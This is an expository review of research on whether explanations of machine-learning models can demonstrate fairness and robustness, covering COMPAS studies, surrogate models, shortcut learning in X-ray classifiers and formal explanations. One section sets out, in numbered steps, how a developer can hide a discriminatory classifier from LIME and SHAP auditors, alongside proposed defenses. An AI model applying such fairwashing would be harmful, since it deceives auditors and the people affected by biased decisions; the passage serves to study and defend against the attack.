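An explanation might still help by leading people to notice unfairness they would otherwise miss. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explaining Models* with 160 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained a logistic regression on COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, with race among its inputs. They then trained a second version on data they had processed to reduce bias. The weight on race fell from 0.177 to −0.036, and accuracy stayed at about 67%.

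Each participant saw one version of the model and one of four styles of explanation. Two styles were global. One showed how strongly each input counted, and the other gave the share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome. The other two styles were local. One listed the changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction, including a change of race, and the other reported what had happened to similar defendants. For each of six cases, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly.

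Participants' fairness ratings partly reflected the model's bias. They rated the model trained on the processed data as fairer and gave lower ratings to cases in which changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. The local explanations exposed these cases better than the global ones. However, the only statistically significant difference between two individual styles was that the explanation listing changes that would have altered the prediction did better than the one showing how strongly each input counted.

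People's prior opinions also affected their judgments. A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral input for predicting crime. They gave higher ratings overall and did not rate the model trained on the raw data as less fair than the other model. Participants who already trusted machine learning to support decisions became more confident in the model's fairness after a global explanation, whichever model they saw. One participant reasoned that the rationale was "so basic" that it "has to be fair".

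These results are good evidence that explanations can draw attention to the direct use of race. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in practice, because the experiment showed people a far higher share of affected cases than they would normally see. Changing race reversed the prediction for 23 defendants in the test data and left it unchanged for 992, so about 2% of cases were affected. In the experiment, two of the six cases each participant saw were affected. An official reviewing defendants as they arrive could read dozens of explanations without finding one that mentions race.

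The experiment also covered only the direct use of race. Dodge and colleagues took the smaller weight on race as evidence that processing had reduced the bias, but outcomes can differ greatly between groups even when that weight is near zero. In the loan model, changing an applicant's group never changes the decision, so the style of explanation that worked best in the experiment would never mention group and would give participants no reason to lower their ratings.

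### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

Some developers explain a black box by training a surrogate, a simple model that imitates its decisions. According to Popoola and Sheppard, Aïvodji and colleagues formalised fairwashing in 2019 as building a surrogate that appears fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. This can work because many simple models imitate a black box about equally well but can differ in how fair they look.

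The loan model has two obvious surrogates, each of which uses one of its inputs.

| Rule | Agreement with the lender's decisions | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | 100% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Approve if income is high | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Approve if postcode is favoured | 75% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Both surrogates match the lender's decisions in three cases out of four. A lender that wants to look fair can publish the rule about income, while a critic who wants to embarrass the lender can publish the rule about postcode. The two rules have the same average agreement with the lender's decisions, which researchers call fidelity, so fidelity gives an auditor no reason to prefer either.

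Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved which kind of error matters. Take the surrogate's output minus the model's output for each person, and average it within each group. Then

surrogate's gap − model's gap = average error in group A − average error in group B

The income rule refuses some applicants whom the lender approves, and they make up 40% of group A and 10% of group B. Its average errors are therefore −0.40 and −0.10, and the difference of −0.30 cancels the true gap. The postcode rule's average errors are −0.10 and −0.40, which doubles the gap. A surrogate preserves the gap whenever its average errors are the same in both groups, even if it makes many errors.

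Surrogates can also be less accurate for one group without anyone intending it. Balagopalan and colleagues measured this on four datasets about adults' incomes, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, then explained the models with LIME, SHAP, small decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. LIME's explanations agreed with the models in more than 85% of cases overall. But for the neural network that predicted bar exam results, agreement was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than for students on average. For the neural network that predicted income, agreement differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The gaps on the reoffending data were small, and the group with the worst explanations was not always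 the minority.

SHAP had no such gaps when it used all the features, because its attributions are defined to add up to the model's output. The gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to some of the features, which is common because short explanations are easier to read.

The large figures measure agreement on individual decisions, so they overstate the problem for an auditor who only wants to read the parity gap from the explanation. That auditor needs the difference in average error, which was at most 4.9 points in the main results. For the income model and LIME, it was 0.8 points, compared with 20.6 points for agreement, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled within each group. Surrogates that nobody had selected to make the models look fair therefore reproduced the models' parity gaps fairly well. People in the worse-served group still received more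 explanations that were wrong about their own cases. In a simulation, Balagopalan and colleagues found that such differences could make decisions by people who relied on the explanations less accurate for one group than for another.

Retraining LIME's linear models with extra weight on the examples they had got wrong shrank the gaps in agreement between groups for the neural networks on three of the four datasets. Some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Balancing the groups in the decision trees' training data did not help on most datasets. In one case, making the underlying model fairer had a large effect. Reducing the bar exam model's parity gap from 14 to 9 points cut the tree's gap in agreement from 7.4 points to 0.8.

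### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

The lender with the income surrogate publishes a false explanation of an unchanged model. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a developer can instead change the model so that an auditor's own copy of LIME or SHAP produces the false explanation. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack and repeats it on the COMPAS data. The attack works because both methods query the model on artificial variations of a real case.

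1. The attacker starts with a classifier that discriminates, for example one that decides by race.
2. The attacker generates artificial variations of real cases in the way that LIME or SHAP does.
3. The attacker trains a second classifier, the detector, to tell the artificial cases from the real ones.
4. The attacker combines the parts. If the detector recognises a case as real, the combined model uses the discriminatory classifier. Otherwise it uses a harmless one whose inputs have no correlation with race.

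Anyone who runs LIME or SHAP on the combined model is therefore mostly querying the harmless part. The detector can often recognise these queries easily, because varying inputs separately creates people who don't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. When Chauhan and colleagues plotted the COMPAS defendants together with LIME's variations of them, the two sets were clearly distinguishable. The attack would fail on the loan model, because every combination of inputs occurs among real applicants and the detector couldn't tell the queries apart from them.

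On the COMPAS data, LIME and SHAP both ranked race as the most important feature of the original, discriminatory classifier. For the combined model, they attributed the importance to features unrelated to race, although the two models made almost identical decisions on real defendants. Slack and colleagues found the same pattern in data on violent crime and on German loan applicants. Chauhan and colleagues repeated the work with nearly identical results and found that the attack's success depended heavily on the detector's accuracy, which they measured with the F1 score, from 0 to 1. The attack began to mislead SHAP at a score of about 0.5 and became gradually more effective as the score rose. It began to mislead LIME only at about 0.75, but then quickly became effective.

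The attack does not change the decisions that real people receive, so an auditor who compares those decisions will find as much discrimination as before. It misleads only people who rely on the explanation instead of making that comparison.

To make explanations harder to fool, Chauhan and colleagues propose SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. In their experiment, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's. But they tested it only against detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector built to fool SHLIME. They also did not check whether SHLIME explains ordinary models as well as LIME and SHAP do. The multiplication may help an attacker, since driving either value for race to zero makes the product zero.

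Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, score explanations without changing the methods that produce them. Their measure, AXE, takes the top-ranked feature in an explanation and finds the real cases with values of that feature closest to those of the case being explained. It then uses the model's decisions on those cases to predict its decision on the case being explained. The score is the share of correct predictions. AXE never queries the model on an artificial case, so it doesn't trigger the detector.

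The test of AXE used ten rebuilt versions of the attack, on the three datasets from the original study, with competing explanations written by hand. Some correctly named the protected attribute as most important, and others named the harmless decoy. AXE gave the correct explanation the higher score in all ten versions. Two older measures, which alter a feature and record how much the model's output changes, did worse: one failed in three versions and the other in seven. For a credit model modified to fool LIME, one of these measures scored the correct explanation at 0.032 and the decoy explanation at 0.148, while AXE scored them at 1.000 and 0.680. The older measures failed because they create artificial cases much as LIME and SHAP do, so an attack on LIME or SHAP can also mislead them.

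The rebuilt models made the test easier for AXE in one respect, because they decided by the protected attribute alone, which therefore predicted their decisions almost perfectly. Discrimination would be harder to detect in a model that also used a dozen legitimate inputs. AXE also measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, and a feature can do this even if the model doesn't use it. In the loan model, someone who knows only an applicant's income can predict 75% of the decisions correctly. Someone who knows only the applicant's group can do equally well by guessing that everyone is approved, although the formula never uses group. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), presents the same experiment as a way to choose between models with nearly identical predictions, which developers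 may want to do because such models can differ in whether they use a protected attribute.

A newer kind of attack changes which people receive which scores. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) keep the same list of scores but gradually reassign some of them to different people, in favour of the disadvantaged group. On a small diabetes dataset, one version of the attack cut the parity difference between men and women from 0.47 to −0.01, and the SHAP value for gender was effectively zero after the attacks. The same version moved equalised odds, another fairness measure, from 0.03 to −0.26, so an auditor who checked both measures would have had reason to look further. On German credit data, the parity difference started at −0.06 and ended between −0.05 and −0.14, so it mostly got worse.

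This attack threatens fairness measurements as well as explanations, but only if the auditor accepts the scores that the attacker supplies. If the altered scores exist only in the audit file, the auditor would find the change by comparing them with the decisions that people received. If the altered scores determine the decisions, the parity gap really has shrunk, and a near-zero figure describes the outcomes accurately.

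### Whether the explanations themselves are fair

Outcome measures can also miss unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard, who reviewed more than 300 publications from 2016 to 2025, describe two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The lender approves both, so comparing outcomes shows no difference. But the model penalises one applicant more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias, which only an account of the model's reasoning would reveal. It matters because a small change in circumstances could lead to a refusal for one applicant and not the other.

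Their survey proposes a general condition for fair explanations. Among people with the same relevant characteristics, explanations should have the same distribution in every group:

P(explanation | relevant features, group A) = P(explanation | relevant features, group B)

Whether a model meets this condition depends on which characteristics count as relevant. If only income is relevant in the loan model, the condition fails, because among applicants with low incomes postcode counts in favour of 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If postcode is relevant too, as the lender might argue, applicants who match on both inputs receive identical explanations and the condition holds. The gap in approval rates is the same in either case. Popoola and Sheppard explicitly distinguish the fairness of explanations from the fairness of the model.

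Their strongest claim is that post hoc methods cannot certify fair reasoning, because knowing whether group membership affects the reasoning requires knowing what would happen if a person's group were different. Observed data can't show that without assumptions about what causes what. This is a serious obstacle for causal fairness, but not for statistical parity, which anyone with the decisions and the group labels can check by comparing rates.

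Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no existing measure captures what they call epistemic fairness, meaning that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them. For example, two refused applicants may receive the same explanation about income when only one of them has any prospect of a raise.

### Which way the inference runs

If a model ignores a feature, changing the feature never changes the output, so every term in the Shapley sum for marginal SHAP is zero. An exact attribution other than zero therefore proves that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs, although these may be artificial. An attribution of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, as the lender with the capped income score showed.

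Even a model that provably depends on a feature may not be unfair, because the feature may be a suppressor variable that only corrects another input. When a feature is a proxy for group membership, an explanation provides only part of the evidence of unfairness. It can show that the loan model gives weight to postcode, but showing that the two groups live in different places requires data about the population.

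A hypothetical audit illustrates why a clean result from an attribution method is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose that 40 of 100 lending models have a large gap in approval rates between groups. Ten of the 40 use the protected attribute directly, and the other 30 use proxies. A flawless attribution method flags the ten and clears the other 90 models, 30 of which still have a large gap. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a large gap only from 40% to 33%. If developers hide the use of the attribute in five of the ten models, the method clears 95 models, and 35 of them (37%) have a large gap. Comparing approval rates directly would identify all 40.

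## Whether explanations can show that a model is robust

A fairness audit can compare decisions that a lender has already made, but robustness also concerns inputs that a model has yet to receive, such as X-rays from hospitals that will adopt it next year. The tester may have no data from those hospitals. An explanation could help by showing which features the model relies on, as LIME did when it showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting". Such a word is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A model that relies on a spurious signal has learned a shortcut.

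### Clever Hans classifiers

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Researchers use his name for models that get the right answers by a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one such classifier, which had excellent test accuracy on horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The paper explains the classifier's decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels. For some horse pictures, the resulting heatmap centred on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. A neural network for the same photographs focused on the horse and rider.

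Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from car to horse. They used the heatmap to choose what to test, and the edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag.

The neural network had a shortcut too, which the researchers missed when they inspected its heatmaps for all 20 categories. They found it with SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps across a dataset so that a person can examine each group. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that developers add to make images square, which was mostly plain blue in the aeroplane photographs. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

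The tag was easier to find because it was common. Someone who checks ten randomly chosen horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing at least one with a tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 1% of the pictures had one, the chance would be 10%.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a model could predict the diagnosis from any feature that distinguished the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Their second had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative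 X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

Models trained on the first dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the second dataset, from Spain, also did badly on the first. To check for other causes, DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models and counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained.

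The tests at other hospitals revealed the failure, and the explanations helped identify its causes. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, image edges, the outline of the heart, or the markers that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

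The researchers checked these findings by editing X-rays. Replacing an image's side marker with the style common in COVID-positive X-rays raised the models' predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Both effects were significantly larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models relied on how the patient was positioned.

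The study's strongest argument for explaining models is that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Neural networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both datasets. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both, a model could score well at a new hospital partly by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that external tests alone may miss such shortcuts, and they consider explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use.

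But they had good reason to suspect the data sources before they looked at any heatmap. They also concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, although some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Someone who saw only those heatmaps would have been wrongly reassured.

Later studies have used the method, with varying amounts of follow-up. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that heatmaps consistently highlighted relevant areas such as the lower lungs, but also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which it treats as possible shortcuts. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites the warning about external tests and checks its own model with heatmaps. In its examples, the model responded to hazy patches and nodules in the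 lungs. As with fairness, such heatmaps are reassuring only if a model with a shortcut would have produced different ones.

### A test with planted signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined that condition with models whose flaws they knew. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the training images of one class, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then calculated a spurious score for the class j that had the signal:

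spurious score = P(model predicts j with the signal | model predicts another class without it)

A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues developed three measures based on a similarity index, which equals 1 when two images are identical. As a rule of thumb, they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range for four heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients, on the hand X-rays.

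| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model on an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

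The heatmaps located the tag well when the explained image contained it, but they mostly failed to reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew where to look.

False alarms were common. On the dog photographs, heatmaps from spurious models had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.88 with the ideal map of the tag, while those from normal models, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. Testing that requires an edit like the one to the Ferrari photograph.

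The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. A high score means that nothing in the spurious model's heatmap would alert a user who sees only clean images. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 on the hand X-rays with the tag, so the normal and spurious models' heatmaps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the heatmaps gave no warning of an unknown signal. That is plausible, because the engineer in their example has no normal model for comparison. She would have to recognise that an odd heatmap was caused by a tag she has never seen.

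Two other kinds of explanation also depended on the user knowing the signal. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, which the user defines with example images. When the researchers supplied the signals as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripe but not the blur. When they supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, its results did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. For a test image with the tag, more of the top-ranked images had the tag, but the user first had to choose such a test image.

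Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely do not recommend it for deployment) to 5 (definitely recommend it). They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
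|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without the warning, each kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, so the explanations made people more cautious. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model just as much. Only about a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with the field, so experienced engineers may notice more than these participants did.

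These findings are compatible with the discovery of the horse tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not know about the tag in advance, but it was visible and appeared in many of the pictures they explained. Explanations are much less likely to reveal a signal that is spread across the image, or one that is missing from the images a person inspects.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than these measures suggest. In one check, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure of known signal detection, close to the 1.000 that ideal heatmaps scored.

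They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated images of shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell spurious models from normal ones, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

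Scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00, depending on the kind of explanation, the signal and the dataset. On images of three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps scored 0.99 or more. They scored at least 0.98 even on images from other classes that did not contain the signal, where a person would see nothing unusual.

So differences between heatmaps of clean images can reveal a shortcut, at least in simple images. However, the classifier had already learned from 70 models with the same flaw. An auditor who could build those models would know what to look for, and could add the signal to some images and record the predictions. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often cannot perceive the information, and they propose using it to build better tools. Human users still face the difficulty that Adebayo and colleagues found.

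SpRAy is one such tool, since it compares heatmaps in bulk. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried it on nine versions of five image datasets and got usable results on only five of the nine. It worked reliably only when the shortcut was simple, such as the brightness of the background behind a small square. In one set of faces with a watermark, only 20% of the images it put in one rare group belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could reproduce their results.

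In two datasets, SpRAy grouped images by features that nobody had planned to study. One was a black bar on some slides of breast tissue, and the other was the background colour in photographs of faces. These may be further shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to test them.

### Adversarial robustness and clear gradients

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, developers generate such attacks and teach the model to answer them correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that this also changes the model's gradients with respect to the pixels of an image. A map of these gradients often looks like noise for an ordinary image classifier, but tends to follow the object's edges and shapes after adversarial training.

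Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained the link with a linear classifier. Suppose that the classifier decides by the sign of the score w·x, where x is the image and w is the list of weights. The gradient is w, and the smallest change to the image that reverses the decision has the size

distance = |w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|

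where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. The more the gradient resembles the image, the larger the change an attacker needs. For an image of length 10, a cosine of 0.05 gives a distance of 0.5, and a cosine of 0.5 gives a distance of 5. The relation is exact for linear models, but Etmann and colleagues found that the non-linearity of neural networks weakens it.

A clear gradient map does not show that a neural network is robust. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) give one reason in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier usually gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores. If a developer adds the same function of the image to every score, the gradient of each score changes but the probabilities do not. The developer could choose a function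 whose gradient is a clear outline of the object, and every attack that worked on the old model would still work on the new one.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kinds of change developers generate, which are usually small. A network that resists these changes may still rely on a hospital tag, and its clear gradient map would then outline the tag.

Making a model robust may improve explanations of it more than explanations help to show that it is robust. Shah and co-authors (2021) found that gradients fail to indicate the features that ordinarily trained models rely on, but that adversarially trained models do not have this problem. Adebayo and colleagues, who cite this work, studied only ordinarily trained models and suggest that this might explain some of their results.

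Small changes to an input can also alter the explanation without altering the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) demonstrated this for neural networks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. For example, suppose a lender scores each applicant by the higher of two credit ratings. An applicant with ratings of 0.701 and 0.700 has a score of 0.701, and the gradient gives all the importance to the first rating. If the ratings change to 0.700 and 0.701, the score stays the same, but all the importance moves to the second rating.

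This model is stable because its score can never change by more than the larger of the two changes in the ratings. An unstable explanation is therefore not evidence of a fragile model, but it does mean that a single map can mislead a tester who uses it to learn what the model relies on.

### Explanations as a training signal

Developers can also use explanations to change a model, for example by penalising it during training for relying on a feature that an expert considers irrelevant. They can then test whether this made the model more robust by measuring its accuracy on data where that feature no longer predicts the right answer.

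Delzer and Bender compared several such methods under difficult conditions. Eight of their nine dataset versions had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In four of these, a shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images in both classes, so only eight training images per class contradicted it. In the other four, the shortcut was similarly strong in one class and uninformative in the other. The ninth was a set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which the follicle's size was a natural shortcut.

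Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem because the validation images had the same shortcuts. On one set of breast-tissue slides, where slide colour indicated the hospital, the uncorrected model classified 99% of the validation images correctly. It classified 55% correctly on test images balanced across the four combinations of label and colour, and 9% on the combination where it did worst.

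Two of the corrections illustrate how explanations can serve as a training signal. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and adds a penalty for sensitivity to it:

loss = classification error + λ × (gradient · shortcut direction)²

λ controls the strength of the penalty. CFKD uses altered images as counterfactual explanations. For example, a bolder watermark might make the model classify an unsmiling face as smiling. An expert recognises that the face is still not smiling, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the correct label.

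Delzer and Bender compared these methods with two that do not use explanations. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors, and DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced sample. The table shows accuracy on test images, averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
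| Squares, shortcut in both classes | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, shortcut in both classes | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Tissue slides, shortcut in both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue slides, shortcut in one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Mean of all nine versions | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

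CFKD had the highest accuracy on six of the nine versions. On the tissue slides with a shortcut in one class, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC helped, and CFKD lowered accuracy on the worst combination from 42% to 36%.

The comparison favoured CFKD in some respects. Its "expert" was a second model trained on balanced data that the other methods did not have. DFR had to reuse images that the uncorrected model had already been trained on, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. Bender also helped develop CFKD. However, all the other methods in the table received correct labels for the shortcut, which CFKD does not need and developers rarely have.

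When the researchers replaced those labels with the ones from SpRAy, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's. Heatmaps that a person could easily interpret also did not necessarily help SpRAy find the right groups on the faces, while on the squares SpRAy often succeeded with heatmaps of lower visual quality.

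## Formal explanations, which come with proofs

Attributions, heatmaps and surrogates leave a tester unsure whether they describe the model's behavior correctly. A formal explanation is a statement about the model that a computer program has proved. The program translates the model into logical formulas or numerical constraints and searches for an input that contradicts the statement. If an exhaustive search finds none, the statement is true. Such programs can prove some statements about robustness and discrimination, so formal explanations give the strongest support to the view that explaining a model can validate it.

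### Two kinds of formal explanation

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, distinguish two questions about a decision. An abductive explanation answers "why this decision?" It is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. For a model M and an input v, a set of features X provides this guarantee if

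for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then M(x) = M(v)

and X is minimal if no smaller set inside it does the same. A contrastive explanation answers "why not another decision?" It is a minimal set of features Y whose change can flip the decision:

for some possible input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and M(x) ≠ M(v)

The loan model approves an applicant if H = 1 or P = 1, which gives the following explanations.

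| Income | Postcode | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Favoured | Approve | {H}, {P} | {H, P} |
| High | Other | Approve | {H} | {H} |
| Low | Favoured | Approve | {P} | {P} |
| Low | Other | Refuse | {H, P} | {H}, {P} |

An applicant with both advantages would keep the approval after losing either one, so only a change to both leads to a refusal.

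In every row, each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that this holds for any model. If the two had no feature in common, changing only the features in the contrastive explanation could flip a decision that the abductive explanation guarantees will stay the same. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Mathematicians call this hitting-set duality, and it allows a program that has all the explanations of one kind to calculate the other kind.

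### Explanations and adversarial examples

Contrastive explanations and adversarial examples both involve a change that flips a decision. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), the same optimisation problem can produce either a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is the smallest number of inputs an attacker must change to flip the decision. This number is one for the refused loan applicant and two for the applicant with both advantages.

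Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a version of the duality for a whole model instead of one decision. Here an explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction for any input that has them, and a counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction. In the loan model, H = 1 and P = 1 are the two explanations of approval, and the only counterexample is H = 0 together with P = 0. Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. The counterexample nearest to an input gives its adversarial example, so for an applicant with a high income and an unfavoured postcode, only the income changes.

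Their demonstration used small neural networks that distinguish handwritten fives from sixes. For one image of a five, they allowed 20 pixels to be either black or white and fixed the rest. The program found 20 explanations, each a single pixel that guaranteed the answer "5". The only counterexample made all 20 pixels white, which led the network to classify the image as a six. As with the loan applicant who had both advantages, each input is sufficient on its own, so an attacker has to change all of them.

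Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, turned this relationship into a practical method. They considered only inputs within a distance ε of the original, as researchers do when they define adversarial examples. A robustness checker, a program that either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that there is none, can then compute an abductive explanation with one query per feature:

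1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature and ask the checker whether an adversarial example exists.
3. If there is none, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end are the explanation.

The lender that scores applicants by the higher of two credit ratings might approve scores of 0.65 or more. Suppose an applicant has ratings of 0.701 and 0.700, and each may change by up to 0.10. If only the first rating can change, the score can't fall below 0.700, so the checker finds no refusal. If both can change, they can fall to 0.601 and 0.600, and the lender refuses the applicant. The procedure therefore fixes the second rating again and returns it as the explanation. If it starts with the second rating, it returns the first. The gradient gave all the importance to the first rating, but fixing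 either one is enough to guarantee approval.

If each rating may change by only 0.05, the score can't fall below 0.651. Neither rating has to be held fixed, so the explanation is the empty set. An empty explanation proves that no change within the chosen distance flips the decision. Researchers call this local robustness, and an explanation can show that a model is robust in this narrow sense.

### A test for biased decisions

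Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove a similar result for discrimination. They define a decision as biased if changing only protected features could flip it, and a classifier as biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They prove that a decision is biased if and only if every "sufficient reason" for it, their term for an abductive explanation, contains at least one protected feature. A sufficient reason with no protected feature guarantees the decision however the protected features change. If there is no such reason, the other features can't guarantee the decision, so some change to the protected features flips it.

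Darwiche and Hirth list zip code among their examples of protected features, so the test can treat postcode as protected in the loan model. Decisions about applicants with a high income are unbiased, because the sufficient reason {H} does not contain postcode. Decisions about applicants with a low income are biased, because the only sufficient reason is {P} or {H, P}.

A second theorem states that a classifier is biased if and only if a protected feature appears in a sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions. That decision can itself be unbiased. For example, the approval of the applicant with both advantages is unbiased, but {P} is one of the sufficient reasons for it. An auditor who sees all the sufficient reasons for this approval can conclude that the lender would treat some other pair of applicants differently because of postcode alone.

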